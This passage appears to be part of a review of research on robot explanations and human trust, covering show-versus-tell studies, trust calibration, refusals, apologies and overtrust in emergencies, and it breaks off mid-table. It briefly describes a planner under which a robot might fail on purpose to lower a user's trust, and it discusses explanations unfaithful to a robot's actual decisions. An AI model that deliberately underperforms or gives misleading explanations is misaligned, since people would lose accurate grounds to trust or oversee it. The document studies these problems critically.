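The objection is fair if it means that a robot's explanation can be useful without being a complete account of its computations. But a passenger who doubts a human driver's reason can judge it by what they already know about people. They know roughly what people can see, that drivers rarely mistake a shadow for a wall, and that someone who claims to look out for pedestrians probably does. A neural network may fail in ways no human driver would, yet its explanations sound human because it learned from people's writing.

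Engineers can also test a robot by rerunning the same moment a hundred times with the shadow removed or the reasoning rewritten, which they cannot do with a person. A developer who presents a robot's text as the reason for its actions should therefore report the results of such tests.

A supervisor needs those results for situations like their own, because the connection between text and action varies with the task as well as the model. They also need to see what the robot has detected and where it plans to go, so that they can check its explanation against evidence other than text. And they need a way to stop the robot that works even if its explanation is wrong.

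Software can do some of the comparing. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap", and proposes checking for it while the robot is running. Such a check could stop a car that writes "slow down" and then speeds up. It would not catch the delivery robot, because moving left is a good way to avoid a person on the right.

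## Does showing work better than telling?

Showing is hard to compare with telling because a video and a sentence about the same robot seldom contain the same information. If passengers learn more from ten clips of a car than from a paragraph about it, video may be the better medium, or the paragraph may have left something out. The few experiments that compared the two also measured different outcomes, including trust, prediction and preference.

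### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot opening childproof caps, a task that is hard to follow by eye. These caps open only when pushed or pinched in the right way, and a video does not show how hard the robot's gripper is pressing.

People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors gave 64 demonstrations of opening three bottles: one without a lock, one with a cap to push and twist, and one with a cap to pinch and twist. The robot's software learned two models from these recordings. The force model translates the gripper's readings into what a human hand would have felt, then predicts what the person would have done next. The other model, a grammar, treats actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull as words and learns which sequences tend to open a bottle.

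The robot uses both models to choose each action. Suppose that after a grasp, the grammar gives a push a probability of 0.6 and a pinch 0.4, but the force readings favour a pinch by three to one. Multiplying the probabilities by these odds makes a pinch twice as likely as a push (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6), so the robot pinches. The real program does this for whole sequences of actions.

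The robot tried to open five bottles, two of them new to it, 31 times each. It succeeded significantly more often using the force model and the grammar together than using either alone. On their own, the two models did about equally well overall, but the force model did better on the pinch cap and the grammar did better on the new bottles.

Edmonds and colleagues then showed 150 people a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display beside the videos, showing the grammar, the forces or both. The grammar display was a branching diagram of the actions the robot was choosing between, and the force display coloured the gripper's palm from green for no force to red for a strong one. The fifth group read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing the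 cap three times and twisting it three times.

Every participant rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle from 0 to 100. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table gives the averages Edmonds and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the videos | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
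| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Live grammar | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live grammar and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

People who saw the grammar, with or without the forces, trusted the robot significantly more than people who saw only the videos or read the summary. Seeing the forces alone did not significantly raise trust.

The text summary did not increase trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's behaviour significantly better than people who had no explanation (p = 0.036). They did slightly worse than people who saw the grammar, but that difference was not significant. The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they reason that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. The text group's results are a good reason to treat prediction and trust separately.

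The evidence on trust is also weaker than the evidence on prediction. The reported p-values are not corrected for the ten possible comparisons between the five groups. With a simple correction, no difference in trust would be significant, but the two grammar displays would still beat the videos alone on prediction.

### What counted as showing

All five groups watched the robot move, so this experiment did not compare motion with words. The displays added information about the robot's internal state that people could not see in its movements. The grammar display also contained words, because its branches ended in named actions.

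The text differed from the displays in timing and detail as well as medium. It appeared after the attempt was over and gave only the main actions, while the displays followed every step. A fairer test would use a live caption that named each action as the robot chose it. The prediction test may also have favoured the grammar display, since people had to name the next action and the display had just shown them how the robot's actions follow one another.

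The parts of the robot that best explained its behaviour differed from those that made it work best. The robot needed its force model to open the harder bottles, but adding the force display to the grammar display raised trust by less than one point and accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the force readings were too tedious to make the robot seem rational. Engineers who chose a display by its effect on trust would therefore leave out the forces, hiding information that someone might need to work out why the gripper keeps slipping.

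### Telling people the reward function

When a robot has a reward function with named features, a program can state the weights. It could tell someone that the delivery robot loses three points for mud and one for each step, instead of leaving them to infer this from its routes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that knowing the weights can also help people teach a robot more efficiently.

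In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain reward functions, some based on features and others on behaviour. They measured how well people understood the reward and how much mental work the explanation took. As the number of features grew, understanding fell and workload rose. Direct information about the reward was effective regardless of the number of features, but giving people all or nearly all of it increased their workload.

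Abstraction, which replaces detailed features with fewer, broader ones, supported understanding better than every other approach except direct information. With complex reward functions, it was also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

An abstraction saves effort by leaving out detail, but some of that detail may matter. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for each metre of gravel, 3 for grass, 9 for mud and 10 for puddles. The table shows three ways to describe these penalties to someone, using the average number of points lost per metre for each group of surfaces.

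| Explanation | Numbers to remember | Average error per surface |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel costs 2, grass 3, mud 9 and puddles 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Dry ground costs 2.5 and wet ground 9.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rough ground costs 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

A person given the second explanation would still expect the robot to take a long detour to stay on grass instead of mud, while a person given the third would think it had no preference between the two. Grouping by colour would also leave two numbers to remember, but if it put grass with puddles and gravel with mud, it would hide the distinction that determines most of the robot's routes.

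In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman and Tucker (2023) tested this tradeoff with abstractions that varied in how much detail they kept and how far they distorted the reward. One set of tasks involved navigating a grid and the other involved colours. They measured understanding by asking people to rank the features and to pick the best demonstration. More complex abstractions increased people's workload, and more distorted ones reduced their understanding.

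A person's other tasks matter too. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers these and related experiments, also varied how many tasks people had to do at once while receiving an explanation. Together, the results suggest a trade-off between giving complete information and keeping workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but the right one depended on the task, the setting and the person.

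These results suggest that telling works better, at least for robots whose priorities can be written as a list. They do not transfer easily to neural networks, which may have no reward function or may not follow it closely.

### Explaining a trade-off with the rejected routes

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a delivery robot that tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The robot shows the user its planned route next to the routes it rejected and states the difference in words. A list of the weights it gives each goal would not show what it gave up on a particular trip.

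For each of these aims, the program searches for a route that would do noticeably better on that aim and as well as possible on the others. It draws this alternative on the map and fills in a sentence template. In one example, the robot explains that it could have arrived 5 minutes sooner, but the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher, and the time saved was not worth it. If no route would do better on a given aim, the robot says that its plan is already the best possible for that aim.

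The sentence contains the same kind of information as a well-chosen example. If w is the number of minutes the robot would spend to avoid one collision, its choice means that

0.4w ≥ 5,

so w is at least 12.5. Someone who merely watched the robot take the longer route would have to think of the shorter one and estimate its risks before they could work this out.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people judge a robot's plan. They gave each participant a set of prices, such as one dollar for every second of travel, and asked whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half the routes were the best, and the program had planned the others for different priorities, which the participants did not know.

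The analysis covered 99 people, who each judged three plans. One group saw the route on a map with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three rejected alternatives, with the explanation. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanation. The study's statistical model implies a smaller difference in the probability of a correct judgement, although the paper's discussion treats the odds as probabilities and describes people as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. The table gives the model's estimates for a typical person and question.

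| Robot's route | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the person's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without the explanation, when the route was not the best, people did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they tended to accept the robot's plan. They were no less confident in these judgements than in the others. With the explanation, their confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 and was better justified.

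This is strong evidence that comparing a plan with its alternatives helps people judge it. It doesn't show that words work better than pictures, because both groups saw a map and the second group's explanation used drawings as well as sentences. Participants could use a calculator, so once they had the figures for an alternative, they could calculate which route was better. The same routes and figures might have helped just as much without the robot's sentences, but no group saw them that way.

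### Text summaries and video clips

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of words with examples. It compares a language model's written summaries of an agent's overall behaviour with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied, high-stakes moments.

Their agents moved around a simulated grid, looking for a key to unlock a door. A program recorded 50 attempts by each agent, describing everything the agent saw and did in plain sentences. GPT-4 Turbo then summarized the patterns in these records. The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent and used the one whose meaning was fifth closest to the average, because the closest summaries were too general and the furthest too specific.

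The user study involved three agents. One could see everything in front of it and opened the door in 93 per cent of attempts. Another could see only a three-by-three patch of the grid and succeeded in 77 per cent. The third acted at random and never succeeded.

After watching a two-minute video of one agent, 192 people saw a text summary and a summary made of clips. They rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5 per cent thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But the text added something new to the video they had just watched, while the clips were more of the same, so some of the preference may have been for having both video and text.

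Each person then saw only one kind of summary, either text or clips, for each of the three agents and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p > 0.3 in each case). The data do not show that the text surpassed the clips, although the paper's abstract describes it as matching or surpassing them on this task. The study could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

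The task measured recognition, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. An agent that wanders at random looks very different from one that heads for the key, so a rough impression may have been enough to tell them apart. The clips also had a built-in advantage, because people who saw them could match one video with another, while readers had to picture the behaviour from a description.

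Many participants liked the text because it interpreted the agent's behaviour for them. One said the video showed the agent turning unexpectedly and added, "The summary explains why." But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, and no access to the network that made the decisions. It reasonably summarised the short-sighted agent's movements as following the wall on its right. One reader thought a rule like this was part of the "code that the agent is using", but the agent was a trained network and nobody had written such a rule.

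Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also checked summaries of six agents. They agreed with about 82 per cent of the points in the text, counting partial matches as half. Every student who judged one of the agents rejected the claim that it often checked for walls around it. A reader without the videos could not have known that this claim was less reliable than the others.

### What examples show and words name

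Examples are most useful for trade-offs that are hard to put into words. A passenger who learned the five weights of Huang and colleagues' simulated car would still have to work out what they meant for a tight merge. A clip of the merge shows how close the car will get. A description such as "fairly assertive" is easy to remember, but two passengers may imagine very different gaps.

Words work better when people can't easily tell which feature matters. Someone could watch Qian and Unhelkar's navigation robot go to door 3 several times and conclude that it liked that corner of the room. After one sentence about odd-numbered doors, they would know what to look for.

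Words can also cover situations the robot hasn't demonstrated. Someone who watched the vacuum cleaner in two rooms could only narrow its penalty for rugs to a range. The statement "I will go up to two extra metres to avoid each metre of rug" gives the exact figure and applies to every room. But such a statement can also be wrong about every room, while a genuine recording at least shows something the robot did.

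Motion also often falls short in explaining why a robot failed. Kwon and colleagues' robot could show that it was trying to lift a cup, but not exactly why it couldn't. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched videos of a robot that failed to hand over a cup because it was slightly out of reach. The six versions differed in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in every version, and without words, the movements meant to show that the cup was out of reach confused them. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, some wanted to know why it had disobeyed them.

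After a robot fails, people often want an explanation in words. *RFM-HRI* (2026) studied failures by a robot that fetches medical items and found that 63.9 per cent of people preferred the robot to tell them openly about the problem. Their preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure. The study recorded what people said they preferred, but did not test whether spoken explanations helped them understand what had gone wrong.

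Showing and telling may also teach people different things. Sanneman's thesis analysed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's, and found two underlying components: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether their idea of the reward leads to the same behaviour. Someone could correctly list the features in a car's reward function and still misjudge its next merge, while someone else could predict the merge from memory without being able to name those features. A test that measures only one of these abilities can therefore favour one form of explanation.

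### Showing and telling together

A robot can both show and tell, and at least one large experiment has compared a combination of methods with each method alone. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) summarises a study in which 665 people had to work out what a robot had done earlier, after the scene had changed. The robot had picked up a piece of wood that it mistook for a gearbox part, taken a detour around an obstacle and put a part in the wrong section of a tray. It could repeat its movements, project images onto the table or floor, or replay speech.

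Combining projection, speech and a repeat of the arm movement worked best overall, but different forms suited different questions. With the projection alone, which marked the obstacle and the path on the floor, 60 per cent of people could work out the reason for the detour. Speech alone quickly told people which section of the tray the robot had used. For the mistaken object, projection or speech gave more people a quick answer but also left more people without one. Repeating the arm movement took longer but led people to the right answer. Ratings of trust and workload were inconclusive.

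These people were reconstructing a past event rather than learning how a robot will behave. *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* comes closer to studying that kind of learning. Its two user studies combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward decomposition, which shows how much each part of the reward contributed to a decision, and found significant benefits for both methods. But reward decomposition shows the agent's own calculations, so this result may not apply to a written summary of the agent's behaviour.

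Neither Edmonds and colleagues nor Admoni and colleagues tested whether people predict or identify a robot's behaviour better with text and pictures together than with either alone. Edmonds and colleagues had no group that saw both the live display and the text summary. Admoni and colleagues propose, as future work, adding clips of each pattern the text describes, so that viewers could check the claim about walls against the agent's movements.

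A program that showed only clips fitting each sentence could make a false generalisation more convincing, so it would also need to look for exceptions, such as a time when the agent ignored a wall. A fair test would give separate groups the text, the clips, both or neither, with equal study time for each kind of explanation. Everyone would then predict the agent's behaviour in situations that neither the text nor the clips had covered.

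## Do explanations lead people to trust a robot as much as they should?

Edmonds and colleagues' most detailed display raised people's trust in a robot that opened medicine bottles. But every group had watched the same robot, so it deserved the same trust from each. The higher ratings do not show whether the display helped people judge the robot or just improved their opinion of it.

Many studies report only this kind of result. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports that a robot's explainability and legibility significantly affected people's trust in both its performance and its morals, while its predictability affected only trust in its performance. We cannot tell from these ratings whether people trusted the robot too much or too little.

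To show whether trust has become more accurate, an experiment needs robots of different ability, or a robot that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose an explanation raises trust in a very reliable robot from 60 to 80 out of 100, and trust in an unreliable one from 40 to 75. The gap in trust between the two robots has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so people's trust is now a worse guide to which robot to use.

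### A robot that reports its confidence

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations with a perfect robot and a faulty one. In their online simulation, a person searched eight buildings in a town. A scout robot scanned each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The person decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the town again.

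The robot's planner was a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The planner kept a probability for each hidden fact, such as whether gunmen were inside, and updated it with each sensor reading. It weighed the risk of injury against the delay and picked the recommendation with the highest expected reward. To explain a recommendation, a program put numbers or readings from the planner into templates, producing sentences such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment."

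Suppose one building in five contains gunmen. The robot assumes that its camera detects gunmen in 90 per cent of the buildings that have them, that its microphone picks up hostile talk in 80 per cent of them, and that each gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other buildings. The camera sees nothing, but the microphone picks up hostile talk. The two possibilities have these relative weights:

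gunmen: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016

no gunmen: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072

The chance that the building is safe is therefore 0.072 / 0.088, or about 82 per cent. It would have been 99 per cent if the microphone had also picked up nothing suspicious. A robot that puts enough weight on speed might call the building safe in both cases, but a teammate who is told the lower number has a reason to put on the gear.

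The faulty robot in the experiment had a camera that missed gunmen, and its confidence tended to fall when another sensor contradicted the camera. That drop in confidence protects people only if the other sensor detects something. In the worked example, if the camera misses the gunmen and they keep quiet, the robot will be wrong but still 99 per cent confident.

The analysis covered 140 people, who each worked with one robot for three missions. When they entered each building, they learned whether the robot had been right. Some heard only its recommendation, some also heard its sensor readings, and others heard its confidence. The table shows their trust in the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their decisions with the faulty robot.

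| Explanation | Trust in perfect robot | Trust in faulty robot | Followed faulty robot | Correct decisions with faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.39 | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Confidence | 6.18 | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust and correct decisions, but neither significantly changed how often people followed its advice. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. People already followed its advice 93.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, which left little room for improvement.

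Correct decisions rose more than compliance did, which suggests that people became better at choosing which advice to follow. The averages allow a rough estimate. The faulty robot was wrong in 16.7 per cent of cases. If people followed a share r of its correct recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones, then

compliance = 0.833r + 0.167w

correct decisions = 0.833r + 0.167(1 − w).

Solving these equations suggests that people given no explanation followed 78 per cent of the correct recommendations and 57 per cent of the wrong ones, while people given confidence levels followed 96 per cent and 28 per cent respectively. These estimates assume that everyone met errors at the same rate, but restarting a mission may have changed the mix of buildings. Even so, people given confidence levels seem to have relied on the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

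By contrast, explanations narrowed the gap in trust ratings between the perfect robot and the faulty one. Without an explanation, people rated the perfect robot about 2.1 points higher. The gap was 0.5 points with sensor readings and 0.03 with confidence levels. In Lee and See's terms, trust lost nearly all its resolution, meaning that a real difference in ability produced almost no difference in trust.

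Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. This is reasonable, since when the robots stated their confidence, people made correct decisions at least as often with the faulty robot (91.9 per cent) as with the perfect one (87.8 per cent). But people were rating the robot's ability, and its camera was still broken. Someone who let it search alone because of those ratings would be trusting it too much.

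People who heard confidence levels also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not show how a decision was made. They could not have known that the camera needed repair.

### Explanations that did not help people decide

Some explanations in the same project had no effect on trust. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an earlier version of the robot that reported only the readings from its chemical sensor and camera. When the camera was faulty, a report that it had seen no gunmen left people unsure what to do. Trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 with this explanation and 4.31 with none. With the explanation, people made 74.0 per cent of decisions correctly, not significantly more than without one.

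The companion paper also reveals a weakness in the comparison. The researchers tested people without an explanation in a first round and people with the more useful explanations in a second, so the groups may have differed in other ways. All 18 people excluded from the companion paper for incomplete data were in groups with explanations. If those who gave up were doing badly, leaving them out made the explanations look better. These problems probably do not account for a rise of 15 to 20 percentage points in correct decisions, but a study that assigned everyone at random in one round would be more convincing.

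### When the robot is new

People who trust a robot can get on with their own work, so how much they watch the robot is a measure of trust. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map about one metre wide. Players had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet. They could not pause the game, so watching the robot made it harder to play well.

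Half of them also heard a short explanation that the robot was "programmed to avoid the comets". On the first two maps, these people pressed more keys in the game and lost less often than the others. By the third map, the difference had disappeared. The change across maps was statistically significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and for losses (p = 0.014), but the differences on individual maps were not.

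The explanation may have mattered less as people saw for themselves how the robots behaved. But everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also explain the change, as could people's growing practice at doing two things at once. The researchers also told participants that each map had a different robot, though they used the same one throughout, so the study does not show how trust in one familiar robot develops.

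The robot probably did not deserve the extra trust. It entered the forbidden squares on two of the three maps, whether or not people had heard the explanation. The explanation described what the robot was supposed to do, but not how often it succeeded. The explanation did no measurable harm, because people reported errors quickly and accurately with or without it. In a busier job, the same reassurance might lead someone to miss an error.

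The explanation had no significant effect on people's ratings of trust, so the questionnaire did not capture the early difference in how they played. However, people did rate the robot as less dependable, less reliable and less worthy of trust after it made an error. This contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that the surveys did not register errors.

One result suggested that the explanation made people's judgements more accurate. People who knew that the robot should avoid certain squares were more inclined to call it faulty after it entered one than after an error-free run. Among people who weren't given the explanation, the difference was not significant. Someone who has only heard "press the button if it hits a comet" has less reason to think that hitting one is a mistake.

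### After a robot refuses to help

A robot can also lose trust when it behaves well for reasons people cannot see. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help because it was helping someone else out of the building, where the player could not see it. Nineteen players read only "I'm busy." The other 19 read that the robot could not come because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, the robot came back after 30 seconds and the game continued in the same way.

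Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason for the refusal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason did little to reduce the first drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). The results were less clear on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 with the reason. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall with "I'm busy" was significant.

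The robot deserved the trust it regained in this game because it had a good reason and gave it truthfully, so the players who read "I'm busy" ended up trusting it too little. But players could not check the reason. A robot stuck behind a door could have sent the same message, and nothing in the study suggests that people would have trusted it less. A version of the game in which the robot gave a false reason, and players then saw evidence that it was false, would show whether people's trust depends on the explanation being true.

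"I'm busy" is also a curt reply. Some of the benefit may have come from a longer and politer message, whatever reason it gave.

### After a robot makes a mistake

Renewed trust is harder to justify when the robot has failed and nothing about it has changed. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with 30 people and a four-legged robot. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in the other. After a planned failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

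In the delivery task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after a success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, the recovery was 38 per cent. No group went without an apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or from answering the same questions again.

People seem to have judged the robot's warmth and competence somewhat separately. After the apology in the delivery task, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s, higher than at the start, but ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. Ninety per cent of people said they would give the robot another chance after its first failure, but only 63 per cent said so after a second. The apology may have made the robot more likeable, but many people still counted its failures against it.

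In both studies, trust partly or fully returned when the robot gave its message, but the studies concern different kinds of trust. Webb and colleagues' players doubted whether the robot was on their side, and a true reason addressed that doubt. Naderi and colleagues' participants had seen the robot fail at its job, so to regain trust in its competence, it needed to do the job properly or let people check its work. Naderi and colleagues suggest supporting a count of bricks with a photograph and a confidence score.

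The timing of a message can also affect trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons for trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. Each could repair trust if the robot offered it when next asking the person to follow, but not if the robot offered it straight after the mistake. The robot was equally reliable in both cases, so a designer who picked the better moment would get more people to follow the robot without giving them a better reason to do so. Webb and colleagues also cite a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results, so none of these reliably repairs trust.

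### People who follow a robot anyway

In some situations, people trust a robot too much before it explains anything. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes experiments by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 42 volunteers to a meeting room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and with others it stopped and a researcher said it had broken down.

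Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. They followed it regardless of how well it had guided them earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

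Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, because the exit was real. But the robot's earlier failures made no difference to whether people followed it, which should worry designers. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Results from a calm laboratory may therefore be little help in predicting how people will respond to a robot in a fire.

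The robot gave no reasons, so the experiment does not show that explanations cause overtrust, but it does show that an explanation can be the wrong kind if it only encourages people to follow a robot. Nayyar (2020) tested explanations directly in a simulated evacuation and found that even uninformative ones made people more likely to follow the robot. Talking also slows people down during an evacuation, so emergency staff learn to avoid conversation.

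### Reasons with no content

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. The best-known example comes from a 1970s experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the request was small, 60 per cent of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier, 93 per cent agreed.

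Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother whose least favourite food was salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third was told how the app supposedly used the details and how certain it was.

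Nobody in the first group chose the salad, compared with four out of ten in each of the other groups. Trust ratings were also similar with empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanation. With only ten people per group, a difference between zero and four could be chance (p ≈ 0.09, Fisher's exact test). The empty explanation also had some content, because it promised "the best result" if people took the recommendation, and some of those who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

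The two-sensor explanation in Wang and colleagues' project, by contrast, did not make people trust the faulty robot more. It contained real readings but did not help them choose. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants entered many buildings and found out each time whether the robot was right, whereas users of the nutrition app never learned whether the salad helped. Empty reasons may be most persuasive when people cannot see the results of following them, which is also when they most need an accurate explanation.

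A poor explanation can also make people trust a good system less than they should. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which people used an image classifier. When its explanations made little sense in human terms, they significantly underestimated its accuracy, even though they had seen how it performed. So if a neural network reliably recognises cups by some odd feature of the handle, a faithful explanation might make people trust it less.

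Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a real explanation both with an empty one and with none. Few of the robot experiments did this. Without the empty explanation, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust came from the information in an explanation or from the mere fact that the robot gave one.

### Trust in a care robot

Transparency has a further limit when a robot looks after someone. Suppose a robot reminds an elderly man to take his tablets and tells his daughter when he misses a dose. It can explain this clearly by saying, "I told your daughter because my settings require me to report missed tablets." He now understands why the robot told her and can predict that it will do so again, but he may trust it less, with good reason, if nobody asked whether he wanted it to report on him.

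A person's trust in a robot can depend on whether it serves their interests, who can change its settings, and who will take responsibility for a mistake. An explanation can give them some of these facts, but it can't give them control over the settings. Giving them a robot they can trust would require changing how it works and then explaining the change.

A robot's pleasant manner can hide its mistakes. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied how competent and how attentive a robot was, and found that people could trust an attentive robot even when it was wrong. One participant said the robot "cared". A lonely or dependent person might find an attentive robot especially easy to trust, and have fewer chances to notice that its advice is poor.

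### Telling people about limits

One remedy is to include reasons for doubt in the explanation. Israelsen gives the example of an unmanned vehicle trying to escape a pursuer. The vehicle could tell its operator how likely its plan is to succeed, or that the mission is not going as expected. The operator could then step in only when the odds are poor.

A large recent experiment tested warnings about limits, though with software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, recruited 418 people in Britain. Each person judged 15 of the system's predictions, each shown with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result. Beforehand, they received one of five introductions, ranging from one with no examples to one with both a confident and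 an unconfident prediction. The fullest introduction also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the prediction.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's judgements of the system and its performance on the cases they saw. If the system is right in 60 per cent of cases, someone who rates it 80 out of 100 is 20 points too high, and someone who rates it 40 is 20 points too low. On an ordinary trust rating, the first person would count as the greater success, even though both are equally far off.

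Only the introduction that disclosed the system's limits reliably affected calibration, and it did so in people's judgements of individual cases but not in their overall ratings of the system. The set of cases people saw mattered considerably more than the introduction they read. Their calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, but they never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues' participants, who did learn the right answers, had a much better chance to work out when to believe the robot.

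Ventura and colleagues also cite a large survey of trust in automation in which the remedies and the measures of calibration varied widely, making the results hard to combine. Their own participants struggled to separate how much they trusted a prediction from how accurate they thought it was. Better questionnaire wording may not solve this problem, which is another reason to record what people do.

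Confidence scores and warnings are only as reliable as the knowledge they are based on. A robot can report that its microphone and camera give conflicting readings, but it cannot warn about a fault that neither it nor its makers have noticed. Huang and colleagues' critical states have the same weakness. A score can also be too low. If a robot is right every time but reports 78 per cent confidence, its teammate may waste time putting on gear.

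A robot can also adjust people's trust through its actions. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that estimates how much a person trusts the robot and uses that estimate to choose the robot's actions. The planner was tested on a table-clearing task with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. It improved the team's performance, and the results suggested that maximizing trust might not improve performance. A robot with such a planner may even fail on purpose to reduce the trust of someone who relies on it too much. Telling the person which objects the robot tends to drop would be more honest, and would lower their trust only where it was too high.

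## Do explanations help people catch and correct a robot's mistakes?

Someone who knows which objects a robot tends to drop can watch more closely when it picks up one of them. They still have to notice when something is going wrong, find the cause, and step in early enough to prevent harm, without interrupting the robot when it is doing well. If the robot is pursuing the wrong objective, they also have to correct that objective, or the same mistake will happen again.

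Catching a mistake and correcting it call for different information. If a kitchen robot stops at the table because a cereal box hides the milk, its software registers the failure, so the robot can ask someone to move the box. But if the robot carries a full cup of coffee over a laptop because nobody taught it to keep clear, that isn't a mistake under its reward function, so it has no failure to report. A person has to spot the problem and change what the robot is trying to do.

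### Finding the cause and the remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation should contain when a robot needs help from a non-expert. Their simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but one of six faults stopped it. Four groups of people received different explanations, and a fifth received none.

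| Content of the explanation | Example when something hides the object |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
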